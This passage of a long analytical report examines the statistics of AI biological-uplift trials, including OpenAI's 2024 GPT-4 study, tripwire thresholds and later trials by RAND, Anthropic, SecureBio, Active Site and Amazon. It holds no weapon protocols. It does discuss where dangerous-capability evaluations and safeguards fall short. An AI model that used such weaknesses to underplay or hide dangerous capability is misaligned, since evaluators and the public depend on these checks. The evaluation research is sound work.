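Marcus's fourfold ratio for formulation comes from 4 of 25 experts reaching 8 with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. A true fourfold increase in the number of experts who can plan a stage of a biological attack would be alarming even if the average score barely moved, but the evidence for one is a difference of three people. If one more expert had reached 8 without GPT-4 and one fewer with it, the ratio would have been 1.5. If the only expert to reach 8 without GPT-4 had scored 7, calculating the ratio would have required dividing by zero.

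Random assignment alone would produce a gap this large about 17 per cent of the time, according to a one-sided Fisher's exact test. The most common version of Barnard's test, which is usually less strict with small groups, gives about 12 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33, though the approximation behind it is crude for counts this small. So GPT-4 could have halved the experts' chance of a high score on formulation or multiplied it many times over.

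Marcus also had five tasks to choose from. If the tasks were independent and each had a 17 per cent chance of producing a gap like this by luck, at least one would do so about 60 per cent of the time. The real figure is lower because the same experts did every task. Marcus also reported that experts with GPT-4 had more high scores on all five tasks, not just formulation, which supports his case.

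None of this shows the ratio is wrong. If GPT-4 really did raise the share of experts who score at least 8 from 4 to 16 per cent, Fisher's test with groups of 25 would detect the increase only about one time in five, even at a threshold of 0.05. Marcus was right to use the ratio to argue for a larger study, but it is a poor estimate of how much GPT-4 helps.

### What size would matter

Deciding whether 0.88 points is a lot requires a standard from outside the data. In Amazon's 2026 study, for example, Gupta and colleagues count an uplift as material only if it is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10 per cent of the scale's range. Both conditions must hold both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to improve a plan they already have.

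OpenAI's accuracy scale runs from 1 to 10, a range of 9 points, so the minimum gain under Amazon's rule would be 0.9. The experts gained 0.88 on accuracy and 0.82 on completeness, both slightly below that minimum. The students gained less than half a point. The experts' result also failed OpenAI's corrected significance test, so it would meet neither condition for counting as material. OpenAI didn't test whether GPT-4 could improve an existing plan, so nobody can apply Amazon's full rule to the study.

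The average gain fell 0.02 points short of Amazon's threshold of 0.9, which is far too small a difference to matter. The 25 experts with GPT-4 wrote about 125 answers, so three more points in total would have raised the average gain to 0.9. In the bread example, Ana alone lost four points for leaving out the yeast. The confidence interval also extends well above 0.9 for any plausible standard deviation, so we can't tell from the data whether the true uplift is above or below the threshold.

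A minimum effect size is still useful, because without one a very large trial could find a gain that is statistically significant but trivial. But the meaning of a 10 per cent gain depends on the scoring rubric. A stricter rubric could halve or double the measured gain without changing what participants had learned.

Medicine has a better way to choose the smallest difference that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate by marking a line 100 millimetres long. Researchers set the threshold at 9 millimetres because that is the change at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same. Nobody has a similar way to relate points on OpenAI's scale to a change in what someone could do, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

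Marcus argues that even a tiny average effect could matter enormously, because it would be "huge" if even one malicious expert overcame the remaining obstacles and made a deadly pathogen. The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose that experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that GPT-4 adds 0.88 points to everyone's score. The share who score at least 8 rises from about 7 to 14 per cent, and the share at the top of the scale, at 10 or above, roughly triples from 0.6 to 2 per cent. A modest rise in the average can therefore come with a large proportional increase in the share of experts who pass a high threshold, and the higher the threshold, the larger that increase.

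But this depends on GPT-4 helping the best experts as much as everyone else. If it mostly supplies basic steps that weaker participants miss, the average could rise without anyone new reaching the top. The argument also depends on information being the last thing a capable person lacks. If a lack of laboratory skill stops people, as OpenAI suspects, moving a few more of them from 7 to 8 on a written test changes little.

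Marcus also gives no threshold for how large an effect must be to cause concern. If any increase is too much, no experiment could be reassuring, because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. By that standard, a better search engine would be unacceptable too. Someone still has to choose a threshold, though his point is a good reason to set it low, especially for experts, and to look at the top scores as well as the average.

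### How to show that an uplift is too small to matter

Once researchers have chosen that number, they can test whether the uplift is below it. Lakens (2017) explains the standard method in *Equivalence Tests*. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the smallest one that matters, rather than assuming that there is no effect. A significant result is then evidence that the effect is smaller.

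The full procedure uses two one-sided tests, since an effect could be too large in either direction. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which reports an attempt to repeat a brain-stimulation experiment, uses only one because only one direction was of interest. A single test would also suit OpenAI, which did not need to rule out that GPT-4 makes people much worse at the tasks.

A test of whether the experts' true uplift is below 0.9 points would divide the gap between 0.9 and the observed 0.88 by the standard error, which is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/25). The gap is only 0.02 points, so the p-value would be just under 0.5 whatever the standard deviation, and the data provide practically no evidence that the true uplift is below 0.9.

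The table shows the smallest limit that an equivalence test at the 0.05 level could support for each cohort, assuming the students' scores varied as much as the experts'.

| Standard deviation | Experts (measured gain 0.88) | Students (measured gain 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Uplift below 1.3 points | Uplift below 0.7 points |
| 1.86 | Uplift below 1.8 points | Uplift below 1.1 points |

The limits are slightly lower than the upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals because the test's whole 5 per cent chance of error is on one side. Halsey explains that an equivalence test at the 0.05 level corresponds to a 90 per cent interval.

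The students' result might therefore support a claim of no material uplift, judged by Amazon's minimum size, if the standard deviation of their average scores was below about 1.4 points. OpenAI could check this from its data. The claim would cover only these students using the standard GPT-4. An ordinary test finds neither cohort's gain significant after the correction, but it doesn't show that the study puts a much tighter upper limit on one cohort's gain than on the other's.

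Researchers should choose the limit before they see the results. Anyone who proposes 0.9 or 1.5 points for OpenAI's study now already knows which of them the experts' gain would pass. The brain-stimulation paper reduces this freedom with the "small telescopes" rule, which sets the limit at the effect that the original study had a 33 per cent chance of detecting. For two groups of 25 and a threshold of 0.05, that is a standardised effect of about 0.35. A later trial that ruled out an effect of this size would show that OpenAI's study had been too small to provide good evidence of uplift, but not that the uplift was harmless, since the rule takes no account of harm.

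Showing that the uplift is small also takes more people than OpenAI had. If GPT-4 had no effect and the standard deviation was 1.86, a study would need about 54 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the uplift was below 0.9 points. It would need about 270 per group if the true uplift was 0.5 points, and more than 100,000 if it was 0.88, because that is so close to 0.9.

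## Whether the study works as an early warning

OpenAI described the study as a potential "tripwire", meaning a test result that signals the need for caution and further testing of a model. GPT-4 had been public since March 2023, so the study came too late to give early warning about GPT-4. OpenAI wanted a test it could repeat on stronger models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published six weeks before the study, explains that such a test was meant to help OpenAI rate each model's risk in four areas, both with and without its safety measures. One area covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

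| Rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI committed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help about as much as textbooks and search engines | Nothing extra |
| Medium | Give experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Nothing extra |
| High | Give people with basic training meaningfully better help, or let an expert develop a new threat | Tighten security, and hold back release until safeguards lower the rating to medium |
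| Critical | Let anyone make a known threat, let an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or automate the whole process | Hold back further development until safeguards lower the rating to high |

To work as a tripwire, a test needs a relevant measure, a threshold set in advance, enough sensitivity to detect when that threshold is reached, and an action that follows when it is.

### The measure and the action

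The study's accuracy score measures access to information reasonably well but the ability to create a biological threat poorly. The experts' uplift is still relevant to OpenAI's medium risk rating. The students' uplift is relevant to the high rating because that rating covers people with basic training, and OpenAI's example of such training is an introductory undergraduate biology course.

However, the study gave its two groups the wrong models for an early warning. OpenAI's framework called for testing a worst-case version of a model to rate its risk without safety measures, and only the experts had such a version. Even a very large uplift for experts working on known threats would have meant a medium rating, which required no action. A large uplift for students could have meant a high rating, but they used the standard GPT-4. Their result therefore doesn't show what people with basic training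 could do with a stolen copy or after getting past the safeguards.

OpenAI's write-up gives GPT-4 no risk rating. The only action it attaches to the tripwire is caution and further testing, which OpenAI recommended anyway.

### No level fixed in advance

The 2023 framework includes a sample scorecard that sketches this experiment. The results would support a low rating if biologists with doctorates and undergraduates with some biology both showed "no improvement" when they had GPT as well as a search engine. OpenAI left the percentages blank and labelled the scorecard illustrative. Taken literally, the criterion would be unworkable, because people given even a useless model would do better by chance about half the time.

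OpenAI didn't set a level for uplift in the study either. It treated an accuracy score of 8 as concerning, but that score applies to a single answer, and OpenAI didn't say how many more people would have to reach 8 before it changed its view of a model. It listed this among the study's limitations and asked other researchers how to set tripwire levels ahead of time. It also expected the dangerous level to change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain. A developer could revise a level when that happens, but if no level has been set, nobody can tell whether the tripwire has been triggered.

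To give an early warning, the alarm level also has to be below the dangerous level. If an uplift of 2 points were dangerous and each new model added half a point, an alarm set at 1.5 would leave one generation of models to prepare. OpenAI recognised the need for lead time in its framework and promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

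The study also lacked the sensitivity to detect anything but a very large uplift.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

OpenAI argued that many modern statistical methods are designed to limit false positives, but that in tests of model risk a false negative may do far more harm. Yet it applied the strict Bonferroni correction in the same document. OpenAI warned readers not to rely on significance alone, and it still concluded that research-only GPT-4 may help experts, but it offered no alternative rule for deciding when a result should cause concern.

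Suppose a developer tests 100 models, each with two groups of 25 people. Ninety are harmless and give no uplift, while the other ten are dangerous and raise scores by 0.8 standard deviations. A false alarm causes a loss of one unit, perhaps a few weeks' delay and another study. The table shows the average total loss if a missed alarm causes a loss of half a unit, 10 units or 100 units.

| Significance threshold | False alarms | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if a miss costs 0.5 | If a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 100 |
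|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18 | 0.2 | 18 | 20 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5 | 17 | 131 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 3 | 66 | 656 |

The best of the three thresholds rises from 0.001 to 0.05 to 0.20 as missed alarms become more harmful. In this example, 0.001 is better than 0.05 only if a missed alarm does less than about 0.8 units of harm, the reverse of OpenAI's view of the harms.

Which threshold is better also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, the 0.05 threshold is better than 0.001 only when a missed alarm is more than about nine times as harmful as a false one. Nobody knows how the two harms actually compare, but a missed alarm that contributed to a pandemic would do far more harm than nine delayed launches.

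A very loose threshold can also lead to missed dangerous models, because people stop responding to alarms when too many are false. At a threshold of 0.20, the developer would get about 28 alarms, 18 of them false. If its staff came to ignore half of all alarms, they would miss about five of the ten dangerous models. With a threshold of 0.05, they would miss only one or two if they acted on every alarm.

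A developer can ease this trade-off in two ways, though both expose more people to dangerous information. It can respond to a first alarm with more testing and stop a release only if the second test also raises the alarm, which makes false alarms less disruptive. It can also recruit more people: with 100 in each group, a test using even the 0.001 threshold would miss fewer than 1 in 100 of the dangerous models in this example.

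### The repeat with GPT-4o

OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o, published in August 2024, included novices with an unrestricted model. That combination is the most relevant to a high rating, and the first study didn't include it. In its account of the trial, OpenAI doesn't state how many people took part or what pass rate would have changed the rating. In the same document, it rated another risk, persuasion, against preregistered thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from across the company, recommended a low rating for biological and related threats.

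A critic who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, read OpenAI's chart as showing that 20 to 30 per cent of novices' answers passed with the internet and 50 to 70 per cent with GPT-4o. The critic put the figure for experts with the internet at 30 to 50 per cent. If these figures are right, GPT-4o roughly doubled the novices' pass rate and raised it above the experts' baseline. That is hard to reconcile with a low risk rating, which OpenAI had defined as help comparable to that from existing resources. OpenAI may have thought that passing a written test was too weak a sign of real ability, but it didn't explain the decision in the system card (the safety document published with a model). Without a threshold set in advance, we can't tell whether this result should have triggered the tripwire.

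### Comparing o1 with experts

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported a different kind of test for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It asked 46 biology experts to compare o1's answers with those of human experts. OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three best that experts with internet access had given in the GPT-4o trial. The version of o1 without safety training won 75 per cent of comparisons on accuracy, 69 per cent on how easy the answer was to understand and 80 per cent on how easy it would be to carry out.

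OpenAI compared the models' answers with the best human answers, which makes these win rates more impressive. It collected thousands of comparisons across several models, but the same few human answers came up repeatedly, so the results are weaker evidence than thousands of independent comparisons would be. The win rates also compare a model working alone with people working alone, so they don't measure uplift. The danger depends on what people can do with the model. A novice might improve on o1's answer by asking follow-up questions, or might fail to notice its mistakes.

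OpenAI also let six biology experts use o1 for a week while they answered long questions about biological threats. All six said it sped up their searches, and two said it helped significantly with information they wouldn't have found online. OpenAI's overview describes this as a comparison of experts' performance with and without the model, but the results section gives only the experts' opinions.

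The Safety Advisory Group rated o1 medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, although the 2023 framework required nothing extra at that level. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o without safety training was competitive with the same expert answers, though it had rated GPT-4o low risk four months earlier.

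### Criticism of the o1-preview tests

OpenAI had already rated o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, medium risk in September 2024. It ruled out a high rating, reasoning that novices would still need laboratory skills that the model couldn't replace. OpenAI was developing a laboratory test but released the model before the test was ready, relying instead on three multiple-choice tests.

The Open Philanthropy critic argued that such a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it. o1-preview didn't fail the test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, where it scored 81 per cent and experts with the internet scored about 79 per cent. A test of unpublished practical knowledge had no expert score. On the third test, about planning experiments with DNA, o1-preview scored 39 per cent and experts scored 60 per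 cent. But those questions were hard even for professionals with special software, so a model could fail them and still be useful to a beginner.

The argument is good, and it also applies to human trials. A small uplift on OpenAI's five written tasks would be reassuring only if helping someone with those tasks were easier than helping them make a real biological threat.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied directly, but its o1 system card includes some of the missing comparisons. OpenAI rewrote the test of laboratory errors to require short written answers and gave it to 19 scientists with doctorates. Every model scored below the scientists' median of 42 per cent, which supports OpenAI's position better than the multiple-choice version did. However, the models didn't clearly fail the test of practical knowledge, where all of them beat the median expert's 57 per cent but none reached the experts'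 consensus score of 80 per cent.

### Why automated tests took over

OpenAI kept the 2024 study small because of cost and exposure, which are also reasons against repeating such a trial for every model. OpenAI found that it could save little without weakening the security or the test. Detecting a 0.88-point gain at the corrected threshold would take roughly 140 people per group, so a trial with two cohorts would expose 560 people. Testing five models that way would expose 2,800.

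OpenAI also said in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. The Decoder noted that the new version followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

Automated tests have advantages over the human trial as an early warning. A developer can run the same questions on every version of a model, including versions still in training, and see a trend. The tests can include hundreds of questions, whereas the human trial had five tasks. They also avoid the risk of teaching participants something dangerous.

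Automated tests can't measure how much a person gains from working with the model. According to the Open Philanthropy critic, GPT-4o alone scored about zero in the o1-preview system card on long questions that seem to resemble those in the GPT-4o trial. Novices using GPT-4o in that trial had scored 50 to 70 per cent. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests, so the gap isn't a fair measure of what people add. But if even part of the gap comes from people working with the model, a developer relying on the automated score would have badly underestimated how much GPT-4o could help.

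Automated tests also lack a control group, so a model's score doesn't show how much a person could have found with a search engine.

### How biology reached "High"

OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings from its 2025 framework, saying they had played no practical part in its work. A High rating in biology now meant that a model could meaningfully help novices with basic technical training create known threats. OpenAI also changed the baseline for comparison from existing resources to the tools available in 2021. Otherwise, the baseline would rise as AI spread through search engines, and each new model could look harmless compared with the previous one.

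Unlike the 2024 study, the framework also uses performance levels decided in advance for the automated tests. OpenAI called these levels indicative thresholds, but the section that introduces them gives no figures. Crossing a threshold doesn't settle the rating, because the Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence and can ask for "deep dives", such as testing by outside experts or laboratory studies.

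In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach High for biological risk. It said it would prepare safeguards while still investing in laboratory studies of novices working on harmless tasks. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as High.

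OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it had rated the model High as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and it argued that several small improvements could together make a model reach the High threshold.

The evidence for an improvement was mixed. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models at solving practical problems in virology. But it correctly answered four of ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. The questions were chosen because o3 usually failed them. Testers at SecureBio thought ChatGPT Agent's ability to combine many sources would be useful to a malicious person. Seven experts who spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version thought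 it could help substantially, mainly people who already had laboratory experience.

None of this was a controlled trial with human participants. OpenAI had acted without proof of danger, putting into practice the argument about missed alarms it had made about eighteen months earlier. The High rating didn't stop the launch, since the framework allowed release with adequate safeguards, so a false alarm would have done OpenAI less harm than cancelling the product. The weakness of such a judgement is that outsiders can't tell what evidence would have changed the rating.

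### A human test of the safeguards

OpenAI ran a human test of ChatGPT Agent to check its safeguards. Contractors with backgrounds in science and technology, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes about dangerous agents, the first without any language model and the second with the safeguarded product. On one topic, the average score was 44.7 per cent without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5 per cent with it. On the other, it was 37.8 per cent without and 36.9 per cent with.

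OpenAI had improved on the 2024 study in some ways. It chose an effect size of 0.6 standard deviations in advance and designed the test to detect it. It then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 for the two topics. An equivalence test, which checks whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, gives p-values of 0.05 and 0.01. This is evidence that the effect was below 0.6 on both topics, though it is borderline for the first.

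This still leaves room for a sizeable uplift. Judging by the published confidence intervals, 0.6 standard deviations was about 13 percentage points on the first topic, where the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from −3 to 15 points. OpenAI later wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which readers could easily mistake for no uplift at all. If everyone took the quiz with ChatGPT Agent second, practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

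The participants used the product with its safeguards in place, so the test provides little evidence of what the model could do without them. The test couldn't have led to a High rating, because that rating depends on the model's underlying capability.

### What triggers a rating now

OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology. In May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That month OpenAI also closed the Preparedness team, which had been responsible for the 2024 study, and divided its work, including biological risk, among other units, according to a Russian news report by Darth Sahara, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным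 рискам ИИ* (2026).

OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating for any of its models, in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 rules, a model reaches High in biology when OpenAI's leadership accepts that the model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Automated results and the Safety Advisory Group's advice inform that decision. A human trial can also inform it but isn't required.

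### When a developer tests its own model

OpenAI designed, funded and analysed the 2024 study, and it sold the product being tested. A worrying result could have hurt sales and delayed later models. In the cost example above, the developer bears most of the losses from false alarms, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed threat. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore set a higher threshold for sounding the alarm than the public would want.

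There is little sign that OpenAI deliberately biased this study. It gave the experts an unrestricted model and used one-sided tests, both of which made an uplift easier to find. It also disclosed that the total accuracy result would have been significant without the correction. But a conflict of interest can also affect honest judgements, such as whether to call a gain "mild".

OpenAI had a practical reason to run the test itself, since only it had the unrestricted GPT-4. Outsiders could have studied the public version, but its refusals would have hidden some of the model's abilities. Giving more people the unrestricted version would have created a security risk. By 2025 OpenAI was letting SecureBio test a version of ChatGPT Agent that didn't refuse, so limited outside access is possible, although OpenAI still chose who got it.

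In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations behind its ratings, by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. In the 2025 version, it committed only to working with outside evaluators when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and when such evaluators are "available and feasible". In both versions, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, subject to board oversight.

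Checking the 2024 study's statistics would require much less access than running a new trial. An independent statistician could recalculate every result from the participants' anonymous scores, without seeing the tasks, the answers or the unrestricted model.

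## Whether other trials bear the result out

Other researchers have run controlled trials of language models in biology, with results ranging from no uplift to a fourfold gain in accuracy. These results don't necessarily conflict, because uplift can depend on the model, the participants, the task and the scoring method. Comparing two trials that differ in only one of these factors shows how much that factor matters. Most of these trials differ in all four, so a larger uplift could come from a better model, less experienced participants, questions that are harder to search for or a more sensitive score.

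The unit of measurement also affects how large a gain looks. OpenAI reported its gains in points, while the best-known later results are ratios. Suppose people with only the internet get 5 per cent of a hard set of questions right and 50 per cent of an easy set, and a model adds 10 percentage points to both. The model makes people 3 times as accurate on the hard questions and 1.2 times as accurate on the easy ones.

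### RAND's teams

The only earlier trial with a control group was RAND's, published in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of three researchers played the part of malicious groups and spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, RAND randomly gave one team only the internet and two teams a language model as well. It added three teams with unusual skills, for a total of 15.

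Experts in biology and in security rated each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9, and RAND combined their ratings into a viability score. The four internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the eight ordinary teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). RAND left the three extra teams out of this comparison, leaving 12 plans.

RAND published every team's score, and these give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1.2 to 0.8 points for the effect of having a model. RAND's scale has a range of 8 points, so the upper end is a gain of 10 per cent of the range, about the same percentage as OpenAI's experts gained on its accuracy scale. RAND measured viability rather than accuracy, so the gains aren't equivalent, but its result is at least roughly compatible with an uplift as large as the one OpenAI measured. Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning a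 biological attack was beyond the models' abilities as assistants, but 12 plans are too few to establish that.

A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The best plan of all 15 came from an extra team of people experienced with language models, but judging by its chat records, the team seems to have done well by reading published research carefully. Only four of the eight experts marked that plan, and their scores were not revised in the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With so few teams, differences in makeup could easily hide a modest uplift from the model.

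OpenAI suggested several reasons why it saw signs of uplift and RAND did not. OpenAI's study used a research-only model, a larger sample and a different scoring rubric, and its participants worked alone on much shorter tasks.

The research-only model is the most convincing of these explanations, because one of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions and its teams went back to searching the web. The larger sample explains why OpenAI's estimate was more precise, but not why it was higher. The scoring could also have mattered. RAND multiplied the biological and operational ratings and took the square root, so a low rating for one reduces the combined score even if the other is high. One team with a model got 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. If the model had helped with operations, little of that help would have shown in the combined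 score. RAND's teams also had up to 80 hours per member, which gave the internet-only teams time to find much of what a model could have told them.

OpenAI tested none of these explanations, and the gap between the two results is small enough to be due to chance. RAND described its two models as dating from the summer of 2023 but didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether either was GPT-4. RAND has since published a much more worried assessment of later models, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

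### Anthropic's trials

The closest match to OpenAI's result is in Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*, which came out about a month later. Anthropic compared people who had only Google with people who also had Claude 3, with or without its safeguards. Those with the unrestricted version had what Anthropic called "a minor uplift in accuracy" and finished sooner. Those with the safeguarded version did no better than the Google-only group on either measure.

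The model card gives no scores, group sizes or p-values. Gupta and colleagues, citing a separate Anthropic report, say the trial had 30 experts and found no significant uplift. Both descriptions could be right, because with about ten people in each of three groups, a minor gain would rarely be statistically significant.

The main confound in OpenAI's study is that only the experts had an unrestricted model. Anthropic tested restricted and unrestricted versions of a model, and its result makes it more likely that refusals account for part of the students' smaller gain, though it doesn't show how large a part. The two trials' results differ on speed, since OpenAI found no time saving in either cohort.

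Anthropic found a much larger gain in 2025. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent, and the group with an unrestricted Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. OpenAI's 0.88-point gain could not have produced such a ratio, because even if the experts without GPT-4 had averaged 1, the lowest possible score, those with it would have averaged only 1.88 times as much.

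Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points, without explaining what the 13 means, and reports no significance test. If the 13 is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 38-point gain runs from about 25 to 51 points. If it is the standard error of each average, the interval runs from about −1 to 77. The first interval would be strong evidence of a large uplift, but the second just includes zero, so chance could explain the gain.

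The ratio is also sensitive to the scores of a few people in the control group. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and an uplift of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. If one of the nine people in the control group had scored just over 20 points lower, the ratio would have passed 2.8.

Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to rule out a dangerous level of help, and later described the stronger protections it applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Although the trial was imprecise, Anthropic used it as the kind of tripwire OpenAI had wanted, with stated levels and a resulting action. Few other developers were publishing such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for only Anthropic out of seven developers. It presumably omits OpenAI's study because it counted only trials of recent models.

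Anthropic's trials are also some of the best evidence that newer models give more uplift. Under the same updated rubric, the ratio was 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The groups were so small that the first two ratios could easily have come out in the opposite order. Every participant made critical errors, so even a score 2.5 times as high did not mean a workable plan.

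### Written tasks with newer models

The fourfold gain comes from the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, in which Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biological questions and longer problems from eight test sets. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

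The gain looks less dramatic in percentage points. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts average accuracy at about 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them. (Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so if they are right, the published 4.16 isn't simply one average divided by the other.) That gain is 12 per cent of the scale, not much more than the 10 per cent that OpenAI's experts gained on theirs. As shares of their scales, the two gains are closer than the words "fourfold" and "mild" suggest, though the scales are too different to show that the models were equally helpful.

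Several differences could explain why this trial found a clear effect and OpenAI's did not. The novices could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models, all much newer than GPT-4, and could check one model's answer against another's. They also had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, but so did the control participants, so the extra time would have increased uplift only if people with models made better use of it.

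The tasks also differed. OpenAI's participants could find much of what they needed online, whereas the novices in the later trial scored very poorly with only the internet, which left the models far more room to help. The long virology task probably left them less room, because Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper it was based on. They thought this had reduced the measurable uplift.

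Assignment was only partly random. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds were each in one group, which the researchers assigned at random for the longer problems. The other ten alternated between working with and without models. Alternating compares people with themselves, which removes differences in ability, but it can leave one condition with harder questions. People may also use what they learn from a model on the next task without one, which would make the uplift look smaller. Nothing suggests that alternation alone could produce a fourfold gain.

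The most plausible explanations are the newer models and questions that were harder to answer by searching. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the models could clearly provide a great deal of information that the control group could not find. This also complicates OpenAI's argument for testing people, because a trial with inexperienced users can understate what a model offers to someone who uses it well.

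### Trials in the laboratory

All of these trials scored written work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that such tests leave out the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger, and that answering the sceptics will probably take trials in real laboratories.

Hong and colleagues, at the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers preregistered one primary outcome, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

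The researchers named a primary outcome, which avoided the kind of argument that followed OpenAI's study. On one task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). Because the primary outcome was named, readers know to treat the result among regular attendees as a secondary finding. Otherwise, a critic could have presented it as the real result, and a defender could have said it was one of many tests.

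This trial had a clean analysis plan but still lacked statistical power, because so few people finished. With five completions in the control group, the treatment group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result, about two and a half times the control group's rate. OpenAI's study also lacked power, but because it had few participants.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks after the trial. This analysis produced their estimate of a 1.4-fold gain, with an 85.5 per cent probability that the models helped. As in OpenAI's study, the best estimate is a modest gain, but the data can't rule out no gain at all. The trial does make it less plausible that GPT-4 gave novices a large practical advantage. If models from mid-2025 helped novices this little, GPT-4 would probably have helped them even less in the same laboratory.

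A smaller laboratory trial led its researchers to question significance testing altogether. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, as did one of the five without it. Random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large about 26 per cent of the time. The paper's figures for the second attempt don't add up, and staff helped people who got stuck, so the completion rates are only a rough guide.

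Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and conditions vary too much for formal hypothesis testing to make sense in uplift studies. They would rather record how a model helps and where it fails. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Observations like this can show a developer where safeguards would matter, and OpenAI could have learned more from its participants' conversations. But a tripwire also requires an estimate of how much people gain, which these observations can't provide.

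They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, so that there is room for uplift. In Hong and colleagues' trial, if nobody in the control group had finished, five completions in the treatment group would have been enough for significance. A very hard task is therefore useful only if a model enables a fair number of people to do it.

### Amazon's trial

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a much larger planning trial, run for Amazon, with 527 participants in four weapons areas. The 139 participants in biology had all taken at least one relevant college course, but none had completed a biology degree, so they were less advanced than many of OpenAI's students. The researchers compared plans written from scratch by 49 people who had Amazon's unreleased model with those by 90 people who had only the internet. If scores vary equally in both trials, that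 comparison is about 1.6 times as precise as one between OpenAI's groups of 25.

Amazon's trial found no material uplift in biology. Amazon's rule for what counts as material is strict and includes a Bonferroni correction, so the model may still have helped even though no measure met all the conditions together. The result shows that a newer model won't necessarily produce a large measured uplift, although Anthropic and Zhang and colleagues both found a large uplift in 2025 models.

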